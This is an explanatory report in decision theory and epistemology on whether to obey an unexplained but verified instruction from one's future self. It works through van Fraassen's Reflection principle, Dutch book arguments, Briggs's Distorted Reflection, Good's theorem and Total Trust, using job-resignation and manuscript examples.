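# Should You Obey an Unexplained Instruction from Your Future Self? Self-Trust in Decision Theory

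## What is the problem, and what does "verified" settle?

Self-trust is people's reliance on their own faculties and opinions, including opinions they held in the past or will hold later. Philosophers have mostly studied it as a question about belief, such as whether to rely on memory or to adopt now a view that one expects to reach next year. It also becomes a question about action when a later self tells an earlier self what to do. Decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences), epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief) and ethics each bear on the answer.

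In *Ethical Puzzles of Time Travel*, a chapter of Emery's *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Time* (2026), Sara Bernstein imagines a time traveller who insists that you do something you do not want to do, such as get a tattoo or quit your job. You are completely certain that the traveller is a future version of you. If you refuse the tattoo, the traveller plans to force it on you. Whose wishes should win? Bernstein points out that the usual reply to a bully, that people decide for themselves about their own bodies and lives, does not help here because both parties are you. She considers giving priority to the later self, to the present self or to neither. These are all views about who has the right to decide, which is a separate question from whether going along with the traveller would be wise.

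Bernstein's traveller is in the room and could answer questions. The problem is harder when the earlier self has only a message. One such message, "Resign today," reaches someone with a steady job and no plans to leave it. Obeying would do harm, but the harm is partly reversible, since the employer might take the person back and other jobs exist. Another, "Burn your only manuscript tonight," reaches a writer who has spent years on a book, and the loss would be permanent. Neither message contains a reason. Both are verified, in the sense that the earlier self has strong evidence that the sender is its own later self. For example, the handwriting matches and the message includes a secret the recipient has never told anyone. In the purest version, the earlier self is certain, as in Bernstein's story.

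### Instructions, advice and threats

People use the imperative for several purposes, and Hobbes complained in *Leviathan* that his contemporaries confused them. He defined a command as "Do this" said "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel may use the same words, but the counsellor draws the reasons from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes added that a command aims at the good of the giver, and counsel at the good of the receiver.

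"Burn your only manuscript tonight" fits this scheme badly. It is worded as a bare command, yet the sender may well intend it for the recipient's benefit. And since the recipient will become the sender, there may be no clear answer to whose benefit the instruction serves.

Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, notes that Hobbes's definition fails to separate commands from requests. For Owens, someone who commands intends to put the hearer under an obligation by communicating that very intention. An officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car has this intention, but a friend who asks for help moving house does not, even where loyalty obliges the other to help. A doctor who advises a patient to go to hospital does not have it either, though a patient who cannot weigh the medical considerations may follow the advice and set aside every contrary consideration they know of. Owens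 also denies that anyone can command themselves, because a command shifts responsibility for an act from one person to another. The neutral word "instruction" leaves open whether that denial extends to one person's selves at different times, which is a question about authority.

Threats and force are a separate matter. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, distinguishes physical coercion, which determines how a person's body moves, from coercion that usually works through threats, where the coercer arranges matters so that the victim must act to avoid harm. A robber who demands your money or your life, for example, leaves you to hand over the wallet yourself. Bernstein's case includes a threat of force, which distracts from the question of wisdom because someone who accepts the tattoo to avoid a struggle has learned nothing about whether the tattoo is a good idea. The messages about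 the job and the manuscript come with no threat.

Plain information would be much easier to handle than an instruction. If the later self had written "The firm goes bankrupt on Thursday", the earlier self could draw its own conclusion. Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason. Epistemic reason-giving points out a reason that was there all along, while triggering changes the facts so that an existing reason comes into play. "Robust" reason-giving happens when Enoch asks a colleague to read his mediocre draft and the colleague, who had no reason to read it before, now has one. A later self might hope that "Resign today" works in this third way, as a favour one asks of oneself. The more important possibility is a variant of the epistemic kind. When a stranger shouts "Duck!", the shout is evidence that something is in the air, even if you don't know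 what. An unexplained instruction may likewise be evidence that good reasons exist, even though the recipient has not seen them.

### What "it is really me" leaves open

Verification rules out impostors and pranks, but it doesn't settle whether the sender knows more than the recipient, reasons well, or wants what the recipient wants.

Even the assumption that the later self knows more can fail, though it looks like the safest one because that self has lived through more. People forget, and a sender thirty years on may have only a hazy idea of what was in the manuscript. What it has learned since may also have no bearing on the choice. Its reasoning could be unsound because it is drunk, ill or newly bereaved when it writes, or someone could be standing over it and dictating the words. The sender may also have undergone value drift, a change over time in what an agent ultimately cares about,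 as opposed to what it believes.

The same instruction, "Resign today", could come from different later selves, each of them really you. One might have watched the firm fail and the staff lose their pensions. Another might be in the middle of a depression and blame the job for everything. A third might have joined a religious order and now regard paid work as vanity.

Bernstein's example of why deference might be wise shows how easy it is to confuse whether the future self knows more with whether both selves value the same things. She suggests that the future self might know that the tattoo will bring great pleasure and start conversations that lead to friendships with like-minded people. But if those friends suit the later self and are people the earlier self would avoid, the future self's better knowledge does not settle whether the earlier self should defer.

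Hobbes set similar conditions for a good counsellor. The counsellor's ends must be consistent with those of the person counselled; he must have long experience of the business in hand, and the judgement that comes with it; and in foreign affairs he must have seen the relevant letters and intelligence. Hobbes also required a counsellor to set out his reasoning as firmly and clearly as the evidence allows, a test that an unexplained instruction fails whoever sends it. He took long and vehement pressing as a sign that the adviser was serving himself, which would count against Bernstein's traveller, who insists and then reaches for the tattoo needle.

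In this report, a sound sender is a later self who judges well, is neither impaired nor coerced, and still shares the earlier self's values. Verification does not establish that the sender is sound. Even a sound sender may know nothing useful, so soundness does not settle whether to obey.

### Beliefs and choices in numbers

Some standard tools make these points exact. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks a boat is as likely to sink as to float has a credence of 0.5 that it is seaworthy. Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing credences when evidence comes in. In the notation of Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, pr₁(H) is the credence in a hypothesis H just before learning evidence E, and pr₂(H) is the credence just afterwards. Under the rule, pr₂(H) should equal pr₁(H given E), the credence one already had in H on the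 supposition that E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this way of thinking with the eclipse of 1919. Eddington's expeditions observed starlight bending near the sun, as Einstein had predicted, and physicists took this as significant support for general relativity.

Expected utility connects credences to choices. As the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act (a number for how good the outcome is) by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. A rational agent chooses an act with the highest total. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a small nuisance, but it can still be the better choice if rain is likely enough.

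A time slice is a person at one moment, considered apart from their past and future. You at noon today and you at noon on your sixtieth birthday are different time slices. Each slice has its own credences and utilities, so the sender and the recipient of a message can differ in both.

Now apply this to the job, with invented figures. The earlier self begins with a credence of 0.1 that the firm will collapse this month. It thinks that its later self would have a 50% chance of sending "Resign today" if the firm collapses, and a 5% chance if the firm survives. The message arrives. By conditionalization, the new credence in collapse is

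(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53.

Suppose also that staying at a collapsing firm would be very bad and resigning from a healthy one would be fairly bad, with these utilities.

| | Firm collapses | Firm survives | Expected utility before the message | Expected utility after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −100 | 0 | −10 | −53 |
| Resign | −20 | −60 | −56 | −39 |

Staying is clearly better before the message, but resigning is better afterwards, even though the earlier self still hasn't been told why. So the standard theory allows acting on an unexplained instruction.

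But the result depends heavily on the 50% and the 5%, and being certain who sent the message doesn't settle either figure. Suppose the later self is depressed, or has turned against paid work altogether, and would have had a 30% chance of sending the message whether or not the firm collapsed. The credence in collapse then stays at 0.1, and the earlier self should stay put. Doubts about the sender's knowledge, judgement and values all affect these two probabilities, because they are doubts about how closely its instructions track the facts that matter to the recipient.

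### Timelines, forecasts and copies

Messages from the future raise the question of whether anyone could make a difference by acting on them. On a fixed timeline, history happens once, and a message from the future was always part of it. David Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976) describes time this way, and Bernstein, in *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, identifies Lewis's paper as the source of what is now the default view. Effingham, in *Time Travel*, calls such positions Ludovician, after Lewis. On this view, the writer's later self would have lived through the night when the message about the manuscript arrived, and through whatever the writer did in response.

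A changeable timeline is one that a message can alter or split. Effingham's non-Ludovician views allow this by adding further universes or extra dimensions of time. Bernstein illustrates one version, which she takes from Peter van Inwagen, with a woman, Meena, who regrets going to the Fyre Festival in 2017. Meena rewinds history to the moment of booking and doesn't buy the ticket, and history runs forward again from there. On a timeline like that, the sender may remember a night when no message arrived, followed by a book's publication and its consequences. The recipient can therefore draw different conclusions from a message on a changeable timeline than on a fixed one.

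Physicists generally accept that general relativity permits travel into the past, as Kutach reports in *Time Travel and Time Machines*, but no one knows whether nature allows it. The question of obedience arises even without time travel, because the earlier self needs good evidence of what its later self would tell it to do, and a forecast can supply that. Consider a writer who has kept diaries for thirty years and has come to wish she had destroyed every early draft she kept. She can predict fairly well what she will one day say about the draft on her desk. Her evidence differs in origin from a message sent by her future self. *Decision and foreknowledge* reserves "foreknowledge" for knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause, and the diarist's prediction rests on causes in her past. But she too has to decide how much weight to give a verdict she has not yet reached.

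In an exchange on AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, an angel reveals that at sixty you will want, among other things, the music of Kenny G. The question is whether you should buy his records now. The philosopher who replied thought it depends on how much you care about your future self and how much you care about that self resembling you. The story raises the whole problem about values without a command or time travel.

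The problem could also arise without an angel if an agent could duplicate itself exactly, let the duplicate live through ten simulated years in an afternoon, and then ask it what to do. The duplicate is not strictly the agent's later self, since the agent may never live through those ten years, but its answer is still evidence of what the agent would think after such experience. If the duplicate answers only "Resign today", the agent is in much the same position as the recipient of the message.

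### Two first thoughts

Most people who hear the problem have one of two reactions, and both have a good deal behind them.

One reason to obey is that nobody is better placed to advise me. A doctor knows more medicine and a spouse may be more clear-sighted, but only my later self remembers from the inside what the job was like, why leaving seemed frightening and what happened next. Hobbes held that where no infallible rule exists, the best counsellor is whoever has the most experience in that particular kind of business, and my later self has the most experience of living my life. It also has to live with the results, which few advisers do. People take pills on the word of a doctor they met ten minutes ago, so it would be odd not to give my later self the same trust.

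The other reaction is that I should not do what I cannot see a reason for. The earlier self has to walk into the manager's office or light the match, and then explain it to the family. Someone who knows the reason for an act can also tell when it no longer applies. A person planning to resign because the firm is about to fail will reconsider on hearing that a buyer has rescued it, but someone told only "Resign today" cannot tell whether the rescue matters. Owens doubts that pointing to an authority's greater wisdom completely soothes what he calls the "sting of command", and the sting may be sharper when the act cannot be undone.

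These reactions conflict less directly than they seem to. Someone who favours deference can say that a well-placed adviser's word is itself a reason, and one the agent can see. An opponent can reply that the adviser's word shows at most that a reason exists, not what it is. But it shows even that only if the later self's opinion is good evidence about the facts, so the earlier self has to ask whether to believe that opinion before asking whether to act on it.

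## Should you believe what your later self will believe?

People usually expect to know more tomorrow than they know tonight. If you were certain that tomorrow, after reading the firm's accounts, you would think its collapse 90% likely, it would be odd to go to bed thinking it 10% likely. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a general rule, which he called Reflection, in a paper titled "Belief and the Will". Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes the rule as

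Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ stands for your credences now, Cr₁ for your credences at some later time, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". Your credence now in a claim A, supposing that you will later have credence r in it, should be r. Spohn (2023) interprets the rule as a requirement to treat your later opinion as an expert's.

You can follow the rule without knowing what you will think. Suppose the accounts come out tomorrow. You give a 20% chance to their looking bad, which would leave you with a credence of 0.3 in collapse, and an 80% chance to their looking fine, which would leave you with 0.05. By the ordinary laws of probability, your credence tonight is a weighted average:

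Cr₀(A) = Σ Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

The sum runs over every credence r that you might end up with. Reflection lets you replace the first factor with r, which gives

Cr₀(A) = Σ r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

The right-hand side is your expected future credence. In the example it comes to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, so your credence tonight should be 0.1.

Anyone who is certain to change their credences only by conditionalization meets this requirement automatically, as van Fraassen showed in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), because their present credence is an average of the credences they would have after each thing they might learn. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from one state of opinion to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditionalization exactly when it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection. But the propositions in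 that representation are formal devices, and the person need never have had an opinion about them. So someone's possible later opinions can average out to their present ones even if they won't learn anything you could write down.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument for Reflection used a diachronic Dutch book, which is a set of bets, made at different times, that someone considers fair but that together guarantee them a loss. The example below uses a £100 stake and invented credences.

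Tonight you think there is a 50% chance that your credence in the firm's collapse will be 0.6 tomorrow. But you don't trust tomorrow's judgement. Conditional on your credence being 0.6 tomorrow, your credence tonight in the collapse is only 0.2, but Reflection requires it to be 0.6. A bookmaker who knows your credences makes you some offers.

Tonight the bookmaker pays you £20 for a ticket that obliges you to pay £100 if the firm collapses. You both agree to cancel the sale unless your credence in the collapse is 0.6 tomorrow. £20 is a fair price because you think the collapse is 20% likely if your credence tomorrow is 0.6. You also bet £20 at even odds that your credence tomorrow will be 0.6, which is fair because you think that is as likely as not. If your credence is 0.6 tomorrow, the bookmaker offers to sell the ticket back to you for £60, which you will then think is fair too.

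| What happens | Ticket sold tonight | Bet on tomorrow's credence | Ticket bought back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence is 0.6, firm collapses | −£80 | +£20 | +£40 | −£20 |
| Credence is 0.6, firm survives | +£20 | +£20 | −£60 | −£20 |
| Credence is not 0.6 | £0 | −£20 | no bet | −£20 |

You lose £20 whatever happens. Either you sell a ticket for £20 and buy it back for £60, losing £40 but winning £20 on the other bet, or the sale is called off and you lose £20 on the other bet. The loss per pound of stake is d(r − n), where d is the chance you give to reaching credence r, and n is your credence in the claim on the supposition that you reach it. Here that is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. If n is larger than r, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of each bet. If they are equal, as Reflection requires, the bookmaker makes no money.

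An obvious reply is that you would foresee the bookmaker's plan and refuse the first bet. Briggs attributes this reply to Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher, and thinks Brian Skyrms has answered it. Van Fraassen deals with a similar excuse in the story of Pierino, a boy who now thinks one block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Pierino sells three marbles for one block today and buys them back next year for nine blocks, losing eight blocks overall. If we say he will refuse the later trade, we give up the assumption that he will then consider it fair.

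But van Fraassen had stopped relying on Dutch books by 1995. He thought they rested on a possibly oversimplified model of decision-making, and that a theory of opinion should avoid its complications. In some cases, obeying Reflection would also make you believe something absurd, however much money it saved you on bets.

### A drug, a dinner and the Sirens

In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you become certain that you will take LSQ tonight. You can then predict that tomorrow you will be 99% confident that you can fly, so by Reflection you should be 99% confident now. But the drug will cause that future confidence, so it is no evidence that you can fly.

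William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves no drug. You are eating spaghetti, and you expect to forget this dinner. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires it to be 0.1 now, while you are looking at the plate. The later self may reason sensibly from what it remembers, but it has lost evidence that the earlier self still has. A sender who has half forgotten the manuscript after thirty years is in the same position.

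Ulysses is a closer match for an agent who receives an instruction. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, and they add more rope. Van Fraassen observes that Homer tells the episode as if Ulysses had no inner life, but readers supply one. Ulysses believes before the song that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but while he hears it he believes that doing so will bring peace and happiness.

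The crew know that Ulysses is giving the order and that he means it. Suppose the order could travel back in time and reach him that morning, before he was tied up, as the bare instruction "Leave the ropes behind." Even if he were certain that it was sincere and came from him, he would be right to ignore it. Circe, the enchantress who advised him on the voyage, had warned him what the song does to people who hear it, so he could expect to want his freedom whether the rocks were deadly or harmless. Like "Resign today" from the depressed later self, the order is equally likely either way, so it should not change his credence about the rocks.

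It matters that Circe's warning came first. Ulysses has a reason to distrust his later self that doesn't depend on disliking what it wants. Without the warning, he would have to take seriously the possibility that he had discovered something at sea, for example that the ship was sinking and the ropes would drown him. The later Ulysses does know something that the earlier one doesn't, namely what the song sounds like, but this has no bearing on whether the rocks will wreck the ship. (Whether Ulysses was entitled to tie up a later self who objected is a question about authority.)

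### Can the rule survive?

Van Fraassen defended Reflection without adding exceptions to it. By 1995 he had a more general version, on which your current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions that you think you may have about it at a given later time. He illustrates it with Piero, a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and revises the figure overnight by a written procedure. If the procedure would bring the figure below 20% by the 8 a.m. news whatever data arrived during the night, Piero's methods would be faulty. Even if nobody bet on his forecasts, the fault would leave anyone deciding at 6 p.m. whether to plan on an umbrella worse off.

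The 1984 formula follows from the general version for someone who has precise credences and always knows their own credences. Take a quantity that is 0 unless your later credence in A is r, in which case it is 1 − r if A is true and −r if A is false. If your later credence is r, you will then expect the quantity to be r(1 − r) − (1 − r)r = 0, and if it is anything else, you will know the quantity is 0. Since 0 is the only expectation you can have later, the general version requires it to be your expectation now. So Cr₀(A and Cr₁(A) = r) = r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r), and dividing both sides by Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r) gives Reflection.

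Van Fraassen argues that the rule doesn't apply to extreme drug cases. If you expect to be dead at a certain time, you expect to have no opinions then, so the rule has nothing to apply to. He extends this to some disabled states of mind, arguing that a person who talks in their sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates isn't expressing an opinion.

Van Fraassen also appeals to integrity. Imagine a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that their own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks they should reply that, having been warned, they will take care to change their mind only for good reasons, rather than forecast their conversion as they might forecast grey hair. If the deficiency turns out to be too strong for that, they will no longer be forming considered opinions, and he treats the case as one of disability. In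 his version of Talbott's dinner example, with a croissant instead of spaghetti, he denies that a forgetful person needs a precise credence. In a year's time, you should have a view about how often you used to eat croissants, but at most a completely vague one about whether you ate one on any particular day.

The defence is ingenious but doesn't help much with a letter. Van Fraassen concedes that there is a continuum between sleep-talking and sober judgement, which includes fear, fatigue, infatuation, and the diner who feels sure he can drive home after a bottle or two of Bordeaux. Richard Jeffrey preferred to restrict the rule to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. If you receive the message "Resign today", the two approaches leave you with almost the same problem. Under van Fraassen's, you have to decide whether the message expresses a real opinion, and under Jeffrey's,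 whether the sender came to it reasonably. The two words don't settle either question. Integrity doesn't help either, because you can resolve tonight to think carefully for the next ten years, but you can't tell from the letter whether you kept the resolution.

### Trust with a discount

Briggs accepts that Reflection needs conditions and tries to state them exactly. Under Qualified Reflection, you must defer to your later credence if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that the evidence you use will be true. This rule follows from the axioms of probability, with no need for bets, given three idealizing assumptions: you know your own credences, the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and you are certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

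Each counterexample breaks one of the conditions. If LSQ makes people overrate their evidence, they fail to conditionalize. If it instead makes them believe false things that would support the idea that they can fly, their evidence isn't true. Talbott's diner fails to conditionalize because he forgets evidence, and conditionalization never throws evidence away. Ulysses also fails to conditionalize if the song moves him to a belief that nothing he has learned supports.

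Hardly anyone can be certain of reasoning perfectly for the next ten years, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect r to be too high. To calculate it, you consider each body of evidence your later self might have when it reaches r, and subtract from r the credence you now think that evidence would justify. D is the average of these differences, weighted by how likely each body of evidence is. It is negative if you expect your later self to be too cautious.

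In one of Maher's examples, your friend Persi, a magician, may know how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that he does, but he is so eloquent that you will be completely certain of it after talking to him. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. Heads is therefore 95% likely, but your credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. With LSQ, if nothing you could learn would justify believing that you can fly, D equals the difference between 0.99 and your present credence, so the later opinion doesn't change what you believe now. Briggs also considers a version in which you might get real proof from God that you can fly. The discount should then be larger the more likely you think the drug is compared with the proof.

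The fact that a forecast of your later beliefs is unwelcome is no reason to discount it. In a case adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs argues that the scientist shouldn't wait for the contrary evidence before lowering her confidence, as long as she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. On the supposition that she will end up with a credence of 0.01, her credence should already be 0.01. The same applies to a writer who is proud of her manuscript and learns that a clear-headed later self, who remembers it well, thinks its central argument fails.

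Distorted Reflection follows directly from the definition of D, so it doesn't determine how large the discount should be. You have to work that out from what you know about the sender. D can be zero even for someone who expects to make serious mistakes, provided they have no idea which way the mistakes will go. Briggs regards such a person's agreement with Reflection as a lucky coincidence, since it comes from ignorance rather than confidence in their own judgement.

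### Why does self-doubt cost £20?

If it can be reasonable to distrust your later self, we still need to explain why doing so exposes you to a sure loss. Briggs answers that Dutch books can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. Someone who believes that they hold both beliefs is only self-doubting, because their belief about themselves may be mistaken but could be true.

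To tell these apart, Briggs takes the bets a person actually makes and asks how they would turn out at other possible worlds, including worlds where the person would have bet differently. Suppose tomorrow your credence in the firm's collapse is not 0.6. You have then made only tonight's two bets, and you have lost £20. But at a world where your credence is 0.6 and the firm survives, those two bets would win you £40. They don't lose at every world, so by this test you are self-doubting rather than incoherent. If a person fails to conditionalize, however, their bets lose at every world where what they learned is true. Briggs adds that self-doubt may not be a fault, and that someone who might be force-fed LSQ ought to have some.

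Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the test is too strict. Suppose you will know tomorrow whether your credence is 0.6, perhaps because someone will ask you to bet on the firm. That knowledge is then part of your evidence, so we may consider only worlds consistent with it. This excludes the world where you win £40. You lose £20 in every remaining world, so you now count as incoherent. Mahtani applies this to a version of Talbott's diner who merely suspects that she will forget the spaghetti. If she was coherent to begin with, it is hard to see how knowing tomorrow what her credence is could make her incoherent.

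In correspondence, Briggs accepted the consequence and replied that a coherent person must know for certain that they will conditionalize, since doing so by luck isn't good enough. Mahtani answers with an example in which a very reliable chess master tells a spectator at a match that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules, quickly runs through the possibilities and correctly works out which player it is, but she isn't quite certain that she has reasoned well. Calling her incoherent seems unreasonable. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and for Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

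Her objection looks sound, but it weakens the defence of conditionalization more than it weakens Qualified Reflection, which rests on a proof rather than on the test. It also gives Ulysses no reason to believe his later self about the rocks.

### Which later self are you trusting?

These conditions all concern evidence and reasoning, so does it matter that the sender is you? Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we judge rationality, the relation between two time slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time slices of different people. His view conflicts with both Reflection and conditionalization. Briggs, replying to a related argument by Christensen, holds that inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to cohere better than two strangers would.

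This dispute matters less to the recipient of a message than one might expect. Spohn says that a later self deserves to be treated as an expert when it is better informed, but may not if it has forgotten things, has been brainwashed or is simply tired. A stranger with the same evidence and habits of reasoning would deserve the same treatment, though with yourself you have the advantage of already knowing a good deal about those habits.

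But what you know about someone depends on how you identify them. Mahtani has argued separately that you can be required to defer to a person under one description but not under another. In her example, a student named Tom knows that Professor Smart is perfectly rational and has all of Tom's evidence and more. Smart secretly earns extra money delivering messages in a gorilla suit under the name Gus. Tom should defer to Smart but has no reason to defer to Gus, because he doesn't know they are the same person.

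Mahtani also describes a card game in which the description matters even though everyone reasons perfectly. You, Bob and Carol each have a card face down. The dealer has secretly chosen one of you as the "mug", who gets a black card, and another as the "lucky player", who gets a red one. The third card comes at random from a full pack. Before anyone looks, you all have a credence of 1/2 that two of the three cards are red. A player who sees a black card will drop to 1/3, and a player who sees a red card will rise to 2/3. So you already know that the mug will be at 1/3 and the lucky player at 2/3. Both will know everything relevant that you know now, plus the colour of a card. If you had to defer to both of them, you would need two different credences in the same claim.

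The solution is that the mug doesn't know that she is the mug. The black card is news to her, but you already knew that the mug would have one. If she found out that she was the mug, she would go back to 1/2. You can consistently defer to Bob, who knows that he is Bob, even if he is the mug. In general, you should defer to someone under a description only if they would know that it applied to them, unless knowing it would make no difference to their opinion.

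Suppose you receive the message "Resign today" with a secret phrase that you once chose and never told anyone. You can be sure that the sender is you, but not which later self. It might be you next Friday with the accounts on your desk, or you at eighty with a failing memory. You could be right to defer to yourself next Friday and right not to defer to "the later self who used the phrase", even if they turn out to be the same time slice. A date and a few words about the sender's health would give you more reason to trust the message than a longer password would.

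The card game points to another problem. Suppose that only one message can get through this month, from whichever of your later selves is most worried about the firm. The sender knows it has the password, but doesn't know it is the most worried of thirty. Even at a healthy firm, some day of the month will look worse than the others. You knew that beforehand, so you shouldn't simply adopt the sender's level of alarm, any more than you should adopt the mug's credence.

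### From belief to resignation

Suppose the letter passes these tests. It carries Friday's date, you have good reason to think you will be sober and well on Friday, and you will have read the accounts by then. You still can't apply Reflection directly, because "Resign today" is not a credence. You have to work out what the sender believes, perhaps that the firm is about to collapse, and then allow for expected error. With the earlier utilities for staying and resigning, resigning is better once your credence in collapse exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. If you could tell that your Friday self had a credence of 0.9, you could expect it to be too high by as much as 0.47 and still do better to resign.

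But the letter doesn't mention a collapse. The sender may believe only that resigning would be best, and that belief combines facts about the firm with a view about what matters in life. If you can identify the factual part, and you trust the sender's evidence and reasoning, you should move your credence towards the sender's. If you can't identify it, you may have no particular belief to adopt, and resigning would mean letting the sender decide for you.

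## When is it reasonable to act without being given the reasons?

Letting someone decide for you is easiest to defend when that person is a future self with the same aims and more information. Assume for now that your future self wants exactly what you want, so any disagreement comes from a difference in beliefs. The case for obeying then starts from a result about information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

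Good's theorem is that when you lose nothing by looking at evidence, you can expect to do at least as well by looking before you choose as by choosing now. In a simplified version of the job example, you think there is a 10% chance that resigning is better than staying. If it is better, resigning gains you 100 compared with staying, and if it isn't, resigning loses you 20. Resigning on your present evidence is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so you stay, which counts as 0. Then someone offers to show you accounts that will settle the question. If you look, there is a 10% chance that you will resign and gain 100, and otherwise you will stay, so looking first is worth 10.

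Skyrms sets out the general proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. U(A, e) is the expected utility of act A once you have seen result e.

Deciding now: max over A of Σ Pr(e) × U(A, e)

Looking first: Σ Pr(e) × max over A of U(A, e)

In the first line you choose one act to cover every result, while in the second you choose the best act for each result. You could still choose the same act every time, so the second line can't be smaller, and it is larger unless a single act is best whatever you see. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s in notes he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

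The person who has read the accounts is one of your later selves, so the theorem also gives you a reason to prefer her choice to the one you would make now. But the theorem has conditions, which Skyrms spells out. Looking must not change the facts. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to prove that it is dry. Similarly, an employee who phones the pension trustees to ask whether the firm is sound might start a rumour that ruins it. You must also be certain that you will conditionalize on what you see, as in Qualified Reflection, and that you will then choose the best act. The compulsive loser in Skyrms's example reasons correctly but then picks the worst option, so he shouldn't want his later self to decide.

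You don't need to say what you might learn. Skyrms extends the theorem to cases where you expect only to think the matter over, provided you now regard the coming change of mind as learning, in roughly the sense of the Reflection principle. So a later self's verdict can be worth having even if it rests on years of thought rather than on any fact that could be stated in a letter.

The theorem also depends on how you evaluate acts. Good assumed a decision theory in which your choice is not evidence about the state of the world. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter puts $1,000 in a transparent box. She puts $1 million in an opaque box if she has predicted that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If her predictions are right 70% of the time,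 an evidential decision theorist values taking the opaque box alone at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000. Suppose she offers you a free look inside the opaque box before you choose. Whatever you saw, you would take both boxes for the extra $1,000. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so you turn the offer down. Your later self would have the same values and better information, but you still wouldn't want it to choose.

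### Preferring someone else's judgement

Good's theorem compares you with a version of yourself who has seen a particular piece of evidence. A letter from ten years ahead comes from someone whose evidence you can't list, so a more general account of trust would help. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision you might face, you would rather let the expert's opinions settle it than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. An "expert" can be any set of opinions worth following, including those of a rational and better-informed future self.

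We need a new theory of deference because experts are often modest, meaning that they aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. Your Friday self may have read the accounts and still wonder whether it read them properly. Reflection fails in such cases. Suppose your Friday self is only 70% sure that its opinions are the expert ones. On the supposition that they are, you should be certain of it, but Reflection requires you to copy the 70%. A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert ones.

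But some experts satisfy New Reflection even though nobody should trust them. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possible worlds. In my version, a firm is either sound or failing, and you think each is equally likely. In either case, the expert is 80% confident in the wrong answer.

You still satisfy New Reflection. If you suppose that the expert has the opinions it holds when the firm is sound, you become certain that the firm is sound. The expert would become certain of this too if it learned which opinions it held, so the two of you would agree. The same reasoning applies to the other world. But suppose the expert has to bet £1 at even odds on the state of the firm before anyone corrects it.

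| The firm is | Expert's credence that it is sound | Expert bets on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.2 | failing | −£1 |
| failing | 0.8 | sound | −£1 |

The expert loses £1 in both worlds. If you chose either bet yourself, you would expect to break even. If you could hear the expert's opinion first, you would do better, because you could bet against it. The expert's opinions are therefore informative, but letting it bet for you would be a mistake.

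If the expert is instead 90% confident that the firm is sound when it is sound, and 80% confident that it is failing when it is failing, the expert wins £1 in both worlds, so you should be happy to let it bet for you. But you can't satisfy Reflection with respect to this expert, because it is modest.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues look for a rule about opinions that matches this preference about decisions exactly. They call it Total Trust:

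E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity whose value you may be unsure of, such as next year's salary or the utility of resigning. E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, which you may not know, and E_π is your own estimate. If you suppose that the expert's estimate is at least t, your estimate on that supposition should also be at least t. This must hold for every quantity X and every threshold t.

To see why the preference requires Total Trust, suppose the rule fails. For example, you value a gamble at only 6 given that the expert values it at 10 or more. If the expert chooses between the gamble and a sure payment just below 10, it will take the gamble in exactly the cases where you expect 6 from it. You would expect to do better by taking the sure payment every time, so you don't want the expert to choose.

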